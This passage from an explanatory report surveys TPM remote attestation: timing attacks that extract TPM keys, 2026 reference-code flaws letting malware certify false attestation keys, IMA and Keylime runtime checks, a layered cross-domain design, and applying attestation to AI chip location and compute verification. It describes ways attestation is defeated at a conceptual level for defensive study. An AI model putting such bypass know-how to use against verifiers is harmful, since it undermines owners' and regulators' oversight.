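| Ordinary user on the machine | Intel, integrated | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Client of a VPN server, over the network | Intel, integrated | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| Administrator on the machine | STMicroelectronics, discrete | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

The network test used a simple local network, and timing would have been harder to measure on a busier or more distant one. The result is still striking because the attacker had no account on the server and only had to start many connections.

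In the network test, the team stole an attestation key that it had created in the server's TPM. It also recovered a key of another type by timing the command that produces quotes. An attacker with a copy of such a key can produce a quote without the real TPM.

Moghimi and colleagues tested eight machines. Signing times also varied on an Infineon TPM, but the researchers found no way to exploit this. Only the Nuvoton TPM produced ECDSA signatures in constant time. RSA signing times depended on the key in the Intel and Nuvoton TPMs, though apparently not enough to reveal the key.

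The STMicroelectronics chip had both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates, and the Common Criteria requirements for TPMs include resistance to timing attacks. This was the second serious failure of TPM certification, after the ROCA flaw. Moghimi and colleagues recommended continuing evaluation because attacks improve after a chip is certified. A certificate still gives a buyer evidence that somebody has tested the chip, but not that a known kind of attack will fail.

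Intel had used an outdated version of its own cryptography library. It learned of the flaw in February 2019 and released corrected firmware in November. STMicroelectronics gave the researchers a corrected version, which resisted the attack. Owners of affected Dell PCs got the fix through an advisory from Dell (2020). Microsoft (2019) warned that after the update, owners might have to take further steps to replace keys the TPM had already created. Windows's own security features did not use the affected algorithm, but other companies' software might.

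### A bug in the shared code

The Trusted Computing Group publishes the TPM 2.0 specification with working reference code that TPM makers can use in their products. This saves them work and should make their TPMs behave alike, but a mistake in the code can appear in products from many companies.

On 11 August 2026, the group disclosed such a mistake as CVE-2026-6726. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that the flaw is in all versions of the reference code through version 184, from 2025. The code keeps keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same area of memory. When it reused a space in that area, it did not erase the previous key's name. As a result, a TPM could confirm that it was protecting a key whose private half was somewhere else.

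This defeats credential activation, the encrypted challenge that is supposed to prove that an attestation key and an endorsement key are in the same TPM. Malware could create an attestation key in software and get the real TPM to pass the challenge for it. The enrolment server would then certify the malware's key, and the attacker could use it to sign quotes showing a healthy machine, whatever the machine was running.

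The group disclosed a second flaw, CVE-2026-6727, on the same day. According to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026), the time the code took to decrypt a message with an RSA key revealed information about the message's contents. By timing many decryption attempts, an attacker could recover the secret in an enrolment challenge without the TPM verifying the key, and again obtain a certificate for a false key.

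Both attacks require elevated privileges on the machine, so an attacker on the network must first break in. This is a considerable obstacle when the TPM protects disk encryption or login keys, but it is much less reassuring for attestation, because a verifier requests a quote to check whether someone has already gained that control.

It is not yet clear how many TPMs are affected. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists 37 companies and projects, which the center began notifying in April. As of 12 August, the paper listed Intel and AMD as affected, four others as not affected, and the remaining 31 as unknown. Those 31 include the TPM makers Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics and the PC makers Dell, HP and Lenovo. STMicroelectronics had referred readers to its own security page. Some of the 31 may well be unaffected,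 but owners cannot assume so.

One of the four was libtpms, which provides software TPMs for virtual machines. Its developers had already removed the weakness when they fixed a flaw catalogued in 2021. The same weakness remained in the shared code for about five more years, which suggests that fixes made in derived projects are not always added to the original code.

Both confirmed cases involve integrated TPMs, which Werling and colleagues recommended because they resist cheap physical resets. Intel (2026) lists affected products from 8th-generation Core processors to the second series of Core Ultra, along with many server and embedded chips. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers most Ryzen desktop and laptop processors since the 3000 series and some workstation, server and embedded models.

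### How a repair reaches the machine

The Trusted Computing Group corrected its specifications, but it cannot update anyone's TPM, so Intel and AMD had to write new firmware and send it to computer makers. AMD did so between May and August 2026, depending on the processor. Each computer maker then has to adapt the firmware to its own models, test it and publish it, and each owner has to install it. Intel and AMD tell users to get the fix from their computer's manufacturer.

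At the end of this chain are server makers such as Thomas-Krenn, whose notice *Safety Information on Intel Products 2026.3 IPU* offers updates that the company has tested on its own systems. Customers who need a newer version can get it from Asus, Supermicro or Gigabyte, presumably with less assurance that it will run well on their server.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) notes that TPM updates are rare, which makes an urgent one especially hard to deploy across a fleet. Administrators have little practice, and the procedure varies between models. On AMD machines, the fix comes as part of a general firmware update, which usually changes the measurement in PCR 0. A verifier that lacks the new reference value may then reject the newly patched machine.

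### What a verifier can still believe

A quote signed with a stolen or falsely certified key passes the ordinary checks. The verifier therefore needs more information about the TPM, including which firmware it runs now and which it ran when the owner enrolled the attestation key.

Installing the TPM fix prevents malware from enrolling more false keys, but certificates already issued for false keys remain valid. For the RSA timing flaw, the Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends revoking all attestation keys after the update and issuing new certificates. The same precaution makes sense for CVE-2026-6726 and for keys that TPM-FAIL might have exposed.

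The owner also has to verify that the update took place. In many fleets, an administrator orders the update over the network, and software on the machine reports success. Malware that controls this software can report success while leaving the old TPM firmware in place. The endorsement certificate cannot confirm the update either, because it can show only the firmware version that the TPM had at the factory.

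The Trusted Computing Group describes several better methods:

- The server can use a newer enrolment procedure in which the TPM's reply about a key includes two identifiers. These match only if the key came from outside the TPM, so the server can reject a false key even when the TPM still has the flaw. The procedure also tells the server which firmware version the TPM is running.
- A server that has to keep the old procedure can mark its challenge with a new label. Only a corrected TPM can decrypt it, so a right answer proves that the fix is in place. This cannot help a TPM that has no fix.
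- Some newer TPMs can have an endorsement key that depends on their firmware. After an update they get a different key, and permanent code inside the TPM certifies it. The option first appeared in version 184 of the specification, so most older TPMs are unlikely to have it.

For the RSA timing flaw, the simplest defence is to replace RSA endorsement keys with elliptic-curve ones, which PC TPMs have had to support since 2015. If a TPM has no certificate for its elliptic-curve key, the owner can use the RSA key one last time to authenticate the new key, preferably while a technician has the machine in a safe place.

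An owner who has to keep using RSA can set a time limit for the challenge, because the attacker needs roughly one decryption attempt for each bit of the message. If the fastest affected TPM in the fleet takes 0.1 seconds per attempt, a limit of 100 seconds allows 1,000 attempts, less than half of the roughly 2,048 needed for a 2048-bit message.

The results of these checks may not stay valid, because some TPMs accept older firmware after an update and an attacker might be able to bring the flaw back. The group advises owners to check each TPM as often as practical unless they know that every model in the fleet prevents this.

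| State of the TPM | What could still go wrong | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected before enrolment | Someone may reinstall the old firmware | Check the version regularly |
| Corrected after enrolment | An attacker may already have a certified false key | Revoke the old attestation key and enrol a new one |
| Affected, with a fix available | An attacker may enrol a false key at any time | Change the enrolment procedure now, then install the fix and replace the keys |
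| Affected, with no fix | The same, for as long as the machine is in use | Use the new procedure and elliptic-curve keys, or replace the hardware |
| Unknown, because the maker has given no answer | Any of these | Treat the TPM as affected |

An organisation that revoked every key on the same day would lock out its whole fleet, so it would have to work through its machines in groups. It could start with administrators' PCs and important servers, where a false quote would do the most damage. Until it finished, it would accept some quotes that it could not fully trust.

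### Fixing the first code in hardware

The obvious answer to MITRE's finding is to check the firmware before it runs, using something an attacker cannot replace. Intel's Boot Guard does this in two ways. The hardware can verify the firmware and refuse to start an unapproved version, or it can measure the firmware, send the result to the TPM, and let the firmware run regardless. The measuring mode prevents the attack tick used, because the firmware no longer supplies its own measurement.

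With a discrete TPM, however, the unlocked reset pin brings the problem back. *TPM GPIO fail* points out that after Boot Guard has measured malicious firmware, that firmware can reset the TPM and enter a clean measurement instead. Telling firmware writers to lock the pin doesn't help here, because the attacker wrote the firmware. The paper suggests that an Intel component that runs earlier should set the lock.

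Intel declined, arguing that an attacker who can rewrite the firmware chip has physical access and could fit an interposer anyway. The author accepted this argument for an attacker who only wants to decrypt a disk once, but not for one who wants to return a laptop in a compromised state. An interposer has to stay in the machine, where the owner might find it, while altered firmware leaves no visible trace.

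The author has the stronger argument about attestation, because the measuring mode is meant to reveal changed firmware to someone who wasn't there when it changed. Intel's position is reasonable for machines that use the verifying mode, which would not start the malicious firmware. An owner who wants to rely on Boot Guard should therefore find out which mode each model uses.

Nobody can repair permanent code, so it should be as small and simple as possible. This is why AMD could not correct the weakness behind the faulTPM attack with an ordinary update.

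### Starting the measurements again later

Another approach is to stop relying on the boot firmware. In a measured late launch, a processor instruction starts a new chain of measurements while the computer is already running. The processor resets a separate group of PCRs, runs a small module signed by the processor's maker, and measures the software that will take over. In principle, a verifier can then ignore everything that ran earlier, including the firmware and boot loader.

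In practice, researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. Han and colleagues list several from before their own work on tboot:

- Wojtczuk and Rutkowska compromised a late launch through System Management Mode, a highly privileged processor mode for firmware functions. Its code stays in place through the launch, and nothing measured it.
- They also found a bug in Intel's signed launch module, through which an attacker could run other code and forge the PCR values.
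- With colleagues, Wojtczuk exploited a different bug in the module to take over a hypervisor in spite of the launch.
- Sharkey built a malicious hypervisor that imitated both the launch instruction and the TPM. A remote verifier should be harder to fool in this way than the machine's own software, because an imitation TPM has no certified key.

Late launch, which was meant to make the firmware irrelevant, can also put it at risk. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues (2014), in *SENTER Sandman*, showed that an attacker could use Intel's version to suppress the interrupts that some firmware relied on to protect itself from being overwritten.

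These cases show that a late launch has never been fully independent of the firmware beneath it. They date from 2018 or earlier, and makers could correct the individual bugs, so they are not evidence that a current late launch is easy to defeat. A late launch still leaves a verifier with much less code to trust than an ordinary boot does, and it is worth having where the hardware supports it, provided that someone keeps the launch module and the System Management Mode code up to date.

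Neither first code fixed in hardware nor a late launch would have stopped an attack using CVE-2026-6726, because an attacker with a falsely certified key can sign the measurements of a perfect start-up, no matter how carefully the real machine measured its own.

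## What does a passed boot check say about a running machine?

Even if the TPM has no flaws, its keys are genuine, and every boot measurement is on the verifier's list, a server that passes the boot check at nine o'clock can be under an intruder's control by ten. The intruder might get in through a bug in a web application, then install programs and copy files without touching the firmware, the boot loader or the kernel file on the disk. The boot PCRs would keep their start-up values, so the next quote would also pass.

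Even a restart may not reveal an intrusion, because boot measurements typically stop at the kernel and its initial file system, before most of a computer's software starts. Malware that runs as an ordinary background service can therefore return after every restart without changing the boot PCRs.

A verifier needs separate evidence about what happens after boot. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, lists runtime state as its own layer of evidence. On Linux, this evidence usually comes from the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA).

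### What IMA records

*IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, divides IMA into measurement, appraisal and audit. Measurement, much like measured boot, records file hashes in a log and, typically, in PCR 10. Appraisal, much like Secure Boot, compares a file with an approved hash or signature and can prevent it from being opened. Audit adds file hashes to the machine's ordinary security logs.

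The administrator writes a policy that specifies which files IMA measures. The policy might cover every program that runs and every file read by root, the Linux account with full privileges.

In the three-digit example, suppose PCR 10 starts at 000. IMA measures a web server (hash 231) and a backup script (hash 118), which takes the register to 231 and then 811. If an intruder then runs a new program with hash 640, the register moves to 082. The program cannot undo this, because the kernel measured it before it started. The boot register stays at 186 throughout.

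IMA does not catch everything that can go wrong after boot:

| Event after start-up | Boot PCRs | IMA's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A user runs an approved program | No change | A new entry that is on the verifier's list |
| An intruder runs a new program that the policy covers | No change | A new entry that is not on the list |
| A malicious message takes over a program that is already running | No change | Possibly nothing |
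| An intruder alters the kernel in memory | No change | No longer reliable |

In the third case, a web server might receive a request that overwrites part of its memory and makes it follow the attacker's instructions. IMA hashed the server's program file when the server started, and that file hasn't changed. IMA has nothing new to measure unless the attacker opens another file that the policy covers.

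The fourth case is worse because IMA is part of the kernel. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews two decades of extensions to IMA, including versions that separate the measurements of different containers (isolated groups of programs) and one that measures text files IMA would miss. All these extensions depend on an uncorrupted kernel. *PRA-TLS*, which uses IMA to help attest applications, assumes that an attacker cannot modify the kernel after boot.

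### How Keylime judges a running machine

Keylime, the open-source system that IBM uses on its cloud servers, can combine boot measurements with IMA's. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes its three main parts: an agent on each machine, a registrar that records the agents and their keys, and a verifier. After a machine registers, each check uses the usual nonce and quote, but the agent sends the IMA log along with the boot log. The verifier replays both logs and compares their entries with its policies.

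The policy for IMA is essentially a list of good files. According to Keylime, it can contain hashes of unaltered files, or of the keys that a machine may load to check file signatures. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* advises owners to create the policy in a secure environment, because a list made on a compromised machine would include the intruder's files.

If the log contains a file that is not on the list, Keylime puts the machine's agent into a failed state. It can also revoke the keys that the machine uses for network or disk encryption, which cuts the machine off. In a test reported in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), a server ran a script that was not on the list. Keylime detected the script in under one second, and the server lost its network access after about three seconds.

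Three seconds is fast enough to limit an intruder's movement through a network, but not to prevent the first damage. The script had already run, and it could have sent a password file elsewhere in that time. The delay also depends on how often the verifier checks the machine. With one check a minute, an unapproved program would run for an average of half a minute before the next check began.

Measuring files does not seem to slow the machine much. The same researchers compiled the Linux kernel, a job that opens many files and runs many programs, and saw no noticeable slowdown. IMA was measuring every program and every file that root read, so they ran the whole job as root to have all of it measured.

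### False alarms and missed attacks

Maintaining the list is harder. Updates cause the same trouble as they do for boot measurements, but on a larger scale, because a routine security update may change the hashes of hundreds of files.

Researchers at the University of Illinois and their partners studied this problem with Keylime and IMA. Wang (2025), one of the Illinois researchers, told Linux developers that the team was experimenting in a simulated deployment environment. The resulting paper, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* by Ruffin, Wang and colleagues, appeared at a conference in Naples in June 2025.

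According to the summary of the findings in *PRA-TLS*, unexpected operating system updates caused healthy machines to fail attestation. Ruffin and colleagues also identified five weaknesses that an attacker could use to avoid detection by IMA. The system could therefore reject a healthy machine and accept a compromised one.

Some of these gaps arise because IMA and Keylime have separate rules for what to leave out. An administrator sets which files IMA measures and which log entries Keylime ignores. Each exclusion may look sensible because it removes harmless noise, but together they can leave a file unchecked. Tightening the rules would close some gaps but probably create more false alarms.

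Ruffin and colleagues generated policies dynamically, which according to *PRA-TLS* mitigated both problems. This helps with updates because, if the owner controls when machines receive new software, a program can calculate the new hashes and add them to the policy before the first machine updates. A more accurate policy probably can't fully close the detection gaps, because the verifier can only judge entries that IMA has recorded, and changing the policy doesn't change what IMA records.

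Automatic approval also moves some of the trust to the source of the updates. If an attacker slips a malicious program into that source, the generator will add its hash to the list.

Removing old hashes from the approved list can also make a verifier reject a properly updated server. Suppose a server has been running since March and in May replaces a program that has a security flaw. Its IMA log still contains the old version, because nobody can delete entries before the next restart. If the owner takes the old hash off the list, a verifier that replays the whole log will reject the server. If the owner leaves it there, the verifier will also accept a machine on which someone has gone back to the flawed version. Regular restarts would help, but many servers run for months because their owners want to avoid interruptions.

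*PRA-TLS* does not give the number of false alarms, so its summary establishes the kinds of failure but not how often an owner should expect them. Two Red Hat engineers who also work on Keylime see similar obstacles. In their talk *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Sturmann and Peters (2025) said that users still needed easier policy creation, clearer results and better handling of updates.

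### A machine designed for attestation

Another approach is to design the machine so that the verifier has less to judge. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026), a team from the University of Kansas, MITRE and the NSA did this for a cross-domain system, a computer that controls which messages may pass between two networks.

Their system passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. An intake program receives each message. A rewrite program changes or removes parts of the header that should not leave, and discards messages it cannot repair. A filter program then decides whether the message may leave, and an export program delivers it. The rewrite and filter programs each follow a configuration file.

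The verifier must confirm that this pipeline is the only route between the networks, that no message can skip a step, and that the intended programs are using the authorised configuration files. Checking whether every other program on the computer is harmless is unnecessary.

Thomas and colleagues condensed their design into five maxims:

1. Only a few predictable and measurable parts of the system should affect the properties that the verifier cares about. They used SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that restricts what each program may read, change or start, to keep all other software away from the pipeline. IMA's appraisal function stops altered pipeline programs from starting.
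2. A long-running program that handles untrusted input needs repeated checks while it runs, but a program that handles one input and then exits does not. The system therefore starts fresh processes for every message. A malicious message might take over the process that reads it, but that process will never see another message.
3. Attestation should not rely on a secret that a brief break-in could reveal, because the damage would outlast the break-in. The key that signs the evidence therefore stays inside the TPM.
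4. The evidence should show that genuine attestation software produced it after a good boot. The TPM will use the signing key only if PCRs 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 hold approved values, which cover the boot chain and the SELinux and IMA policies. A machine that started differently cannot sign at all.
5. The system should measure each layer before the layers that depend on it.

The fifth maxim is about timing. Suppose the system checked a configuration file first and the kernel last. An attacker who already controlled the kernel could present a clean copy of the file for the first check, put the malicious copy back, and repair the kernel before it was checked. Both checks would pass. If the system checks the kernel first, the attacker has to leave it clean for that check, then take it over again in the seconds before the file is checked.

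The kernel cannot restart for every message, so by the second maxim it needs repeated checks. The system uses the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which examines the kernel's code and important data in memory. LKIM does not need to identify the flaw that let an attacker in, because the attacker has to change something lasting to keep control, such as a table that determines which code the kernel runs for each request, and there are relatively few such places. The NSA has a long history with this idea. Pendergrass and McGill (2013) describe a technique for periodically checking running software that they developed with the agency's research directorate.

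### Which attackers the design excludes

The design assumes an attacker who can log in as root, change many files, send malicious messages, and boot the machine with other software. The attacker can also take over the running kernel and later restore it to hide the intrusion.

Thomas and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter the hardware or the UEFI firmware, either in the supply chain or after delivery. Their design therefore does not address the interposers, TPM resets and firmware implants that other researchers have demonstrated. They also assume that an attacker cannot wait for a check to begin and corrupt the system during the check.

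Thomas and colleagues also exclude attackers who tailor their methods to this particular system. They would have preferred not to, but with the software available, they had to break two of their own maxims.

LKIM runs on the kernel it inspects and relies on that kernel for information, contrary to the fifth maxim. A sufficiently specialised attack could make the kernel give it false information. Older versions avoided this by running in a separate virtual machine with read-only access to the kernel's memory, but they required Xen, a hypervisor that people now rarely use to run Linux. Thomas and colleagues recommend a new version for a more common hypervisor.

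The other compromise concerns access to the signing key. The key never leaves the TPM in usable form, but the TPM also has to distinguish signing requests made by the attestation software from those made by an intruder's program. TPMs have a feature called localities that could label requests by their source, but Linux has no standard way to set the labels, so the prototype relies on a secret file instead. A start-up script decrypts the file, stores it where only the signing program may read it, and extends PCR 11 so that the TPM will not decrypt it again until the next boot. This goes against the third maxim, because someone who controlled the kernel even briefly could copy the file and keep requesting signatures after the kernel was clean again.

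### What the tests found

Thomas and colleagues attacked their own prototype at several levels:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Change each measured part of the boot process in turn | The TPM's values differed, so the signing key was unavailable |
| Insert a malicious module into the running kernel | The next LKIM check revealed it |
| Replace the SELinux policy while the kernel was corrupted | The policy check revealed it |
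| Replace each pipeline program or configuration file | Attestation revealed it, and IMA stopped altered programs from starting |
| Use a corrupted kernel to turn off IMA | This worked, and an attacker could then have replaced the checking programs with fakes |

The exclusion for specialised attackers covers the last attack, but the attack shows that the exclusion matters in practice. The team did not try to replay old evidence or forge a signature, and relied on the nonce and the TPM's rules to prevent both. The kernel module came from an existing test kit. The results are good evidence that the checks work against typical attacks, but Thomas and colleagues do not report a test by outsiders trying to defeat this design.

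A formal analysis examined the order of the checks. Software searched every sequence in which an attacker could corrupt and repair parts of the system for one that would pass all the checks. It found successful attacks when the attacker had no limits. It found none once the team added the exclusions, but relaxing any one of them made attacks possible again. The analysis assumed that a working check always detects a corrupted target, so it tested how the checks work together without measuring how reliable each one is.

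Attestation reduced speed only slightly. On a four-core desktop, the pipeline processed 84,060 requests in ten minutes without attestation and 82,956 with a check every 15 seconds, or 1.3% fewer. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer. An nginx web server handled about 2% fewer requests at the same interval. The paper lists 0.7% for nginx, but this matches its figures for a check every 30 seconds.

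A complete check took 5.48 seconds on average, including 5.05 seconds for LKIM. With checks every 15 seconds, the machine spent more than a third of its time attesting. A computer with fewer cores might slow down more.

The prototype used a software emulator instead of a physical TPM. This probably had little effect on speed, because checking the kernel took most of the time. But the emulator gives the signing key no hardware protection, so the tests did not show how the complete design would perform with a real chip.

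### From a message filter to an office PC

The cross-domain system is easier to judge than an office computer because its owner decides in advance what it is for. It has a handful of important programs, which change only when the owner changes them. Still, the owner has to issue a new signing key, or sign a new rule for using the old one, whenever the approved boot values change. This is manageable for one machine at a network boundary, but it is much more work for thousands of PCs that update every month.

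An office PC also breaks the second maxim, because its browser and email program stay open for hours and handle material from strangers. A tool could check a browser's memory as LKIM checks the kernel's, but Thomas and colleagues consider such tools delicate, because each has to follow the source code of one specific program. They expect them to be rarely worthwhile for anything but the kernel. Many office PCs run Windows, which lacks IMA, though LKIM has a Windows counterpart called WinKIM.

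The Keylime study looked at ordinary software that changes, while the cross-domain prototype involved a system whose owners had removed most of the reasons for change, so their results cannot be compared as error rates. Both are consistent with the view that in-depth attestation works best on a machine with a narrow and stable purpose.

An office might be able to attest one sensitive application instead of the whole PC. Thomas and colleagues outline such a system for confidential documents. Before a workstation could open a document, a separate verifier would check the workstation's boot state, kernel and document program, then issue a short-lived certificate. The rest of the PC could change freely as long as SELinux kept it away from the documents. They have not built this system or a second design that would use confidential computing to separate LKIM from the kernel.

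The cross-domain design still appears to be in the laboratory. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2025) call it "an experiment in runtime attestation" in *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, and a progress report, SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, describes a demonstration on a virtual machine. LKIM is further along, since the prototype used a version from Invary, a company that makes software for checking running systems. Petz, another team member, lists continuing attestation research for the NSA.

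## What carries over to verifying AI compute?

AI compute verification means checking claims about where AI chips are or what their owners use them for. A government might want such checks to enforce export controls or to find out whether a rival is keeping to a treaty. The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU), which do the huge number of calculations that AI models need. Some proposals would have accelerators sign evidence about themselves, much as a TPM does.

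*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, and four include cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Seven include on-site inspectors, so most do not rely on attestation alone.

The claims that a verifier might want to check differ greatly in difficulty:

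| Claim | Example | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This is a particular H100 that left the factory in 2024 | A key that only this chip holds |
| Location | The chip is in Malaysia | Evidence that depends on where the chip physically is |
| Firmware | The chip runs an approved version | A signed report and reference values |
| Workload | The chip helped train this model on this data | A record of the computation |
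| Limit | The owner used fewer than 10^25 operations to train the model | Records from every chip involved, and evidence that no others took part |

TPM attestation offers a close model for identity and firmware but not for the other three.

### From a TPM quote to a GPU report

Some accelerators already have most of the parts needed for remote attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the H100 as having keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that checks the firmware's signature, and signed attestation reports. Nvidia added these features for confidential computing, which isolates a customer's workload from whoever operates the machine and attests to what the machine loaded.

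MITRE's draft framework for continuous attestation covers GPUs as well as ordinary servers. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that a GPU should supply, and each item has a rough counterpart in a TPM:

| TPM attestation | AI accelerator |
|---|---|
| Endorsement key | A key fused into the GPU at manufacture |
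| TPM maker's certificate | A certificate chain that leads to the GPU maker's root key |
| Quote of PCR values | A signed report of the GPU's model, firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential computing is on |
| Nonce | A nonce derived from the same inputs as the main processor's |
| Reference values | Minimum firmware and driver versions |
| Verifier | Nvidia's online attestation service, or a verifier that checks the maker's signature itself |

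The shared inputs for the nonce matter because a server's main processor and its GPUs usually have separate roots of trust from different companies. Without shared inputs, an operator could combine fresh evidence from a healthy processor with an old report from another GPU. A nonce alone would not stop the operator from forwarding the live challenge to a GPU in another building.

Every GPU in a server has to produce its own report under the framework, and if one fails, the whole server fails. Spina and colleagues offer the GPU requirements only as guidance, because vendors' methods differ and are still changing.

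### From signed firmware to a training run

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a regulator wants to check that a company has stayed below this number, and that each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second on average. Reaching the threshold then takes

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 accelerator-seconds.

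A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would reach the limit in about 29 days. The GPUs' firmware reports would be the same whether a training run lasted 28 days and stayed within the limit or lasted 30 days and exceeded it. They would also be the same if the cluster had spent the month answering chatbot questions or simulating the weather.

To get from the firmware to the limit, the verifier would also have to establish:

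1. which software the server loaded and ran on the GPUs;
2. which model and data that software worked on;
3. how many operations it performed;
4. which other accelerators worked on the same model;
5. that no undeclared accelerators took part.

The MITRE framework helps with the first two. A file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing it at every start would take too long. Spina and colleagues would instead encrypt the file so that decrypting it reveals any change. They would also measure the files that configure a model's safety filters. They warn that measurements may miss code that a program fetches or generates as it runs, which is common in AI software. They also warn that GPU makers have no standard way to report what a workload is doing inside the chip.

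These controls suit a company that wants to show customers it is running an approved, unaltered model. They reveal little about how much computation went into training a new model.

Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove more, for instance that it had run a particular safety test, without revealing the model. Ansari, relying on earlier work, writes that Nvidia's version did not yet support workloads across several GPUs. This limit may be out of date, because the MITRE draft, published a month later, has rules for servers with eight GPUs. But eight valid reports would still cover only eight chips, and a large training run may use thousands.

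Proof-of-training methods come closer to checking the claim itself. In a version that Ansari attributes to Shavit, each chip's firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the weights and records its hash. Inspectors later collect logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's declared training record. They can repeat part of the training from one snapshot and see whether they arrive at the next. Because the developer wants to keep the model secret, both sides would have to agree on a neutral computer cluster for this work. Ansari judges that the approach still needs research and development.

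A log cannot reveal a run that nobody recorded or declared. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer hides the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by splitting it into 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. Each run looks small unless somebody links it to the others.

Undeclared chips are even harder to verify, because attestation does not help with a chip that is outside the system and never receives a challenge. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but it searched only for large facilities, and those it identified housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed to violate an agreement falls, its provisions on hidden capacity will be the first to become unenforceable.

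### Does a stored location tag prove location?

NIST and several companies built a system that used TPMs to check where servers were. They wanted to help organisations that rent cloud computers keep their data in a particular country. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, describe how it worked:

1. While setting up a server, the organisation wrote a location tag into the TPM's permanent memory.
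2. Each time the hypervisor started, the server extended the tag into the TPM's measurements.
3. The server sent a quote that covered both its boot software and the tag to a verifier, called the trust authority.
4. The verifier compared them with the values recorded during setup.
5. The cloud's management software placed work only on servers that passed, and the checks continued while the servers ran.

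A server tagged for Virginia would still pass the check if somebody moved it to another country, because its TPM would still hold the Virginia tag. Bartock and colleagues suggest checks as often as every five minutes, but every check would compare the same stored tag with the same recorded value.

The quote proves that someone once wrote "Virginia" into this TPM. That was enough for the problem NIST had in mind, in which software moves a workload to a server in the wrong country. The cloud company had no reason to record false locations for its own data centers. But a chip smuggler moves the hardware, and the tag stored in the TPM moves with it.

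Measuring the delay of a reply gives evidence about physical distance. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending the challenge, the chip is within 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer through optical fibre, where light is slower. Forwarding the challenge through another computer would only add to the delay.

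The method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but cannot show that it is far away, because the owner can deliberately delay a reply and network congestion can also slow it. A 30-millisecond reply from a chip supposedly in Singapore is therefore suspicious but does not show that the chip is in China. The 600-kilometre circle also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS, but harder to fool and precise enough for enforcing export controls.

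The location check depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. If an owner could copy the key out, a small computer in Singapore could answer the challenges after the chip had been moved to China, and the measured delay would reflect the small computer's location rather than the chip's.

Ansari thinks software-based delay checks are possible in the near term and cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends combining timed challenges, or pings, with physical inspections. CSET expects the main benefits to be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, and argues that the method's significant shortcomings have received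 too little attention.

### What US bills and Nvidia's software rely on

Eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require AI chipmakers to equip their chips with location-verification technology before exporting them.

A House committee passed a broader version in March 2026. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. Timed pings are one option among several. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require chip security mechanisms for exported chips.

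In mid-November 2026, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman wrote that month that the final text was due in December. One permitted method is "company attestations", which appears to mean ordinary declarations by a company rather than signed reports from a chip.

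| Method | What it relies on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Access to the site, preferably at short notice | The owner moves chips between visits |
| Company declaration | Honesty and the threat of penalties | The company lies or does not know |
| Timed ping | The chip's key and a landmark server nearby | Somebody copies the key |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Software on the server, operating data and network delay | The operator alters or removes the software |

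Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise inspections, so an owner might have time to move incriminating chips. The objection is reasonable whatever the technology, because a monthly audit on a known date would reveal little about the rest of the month.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

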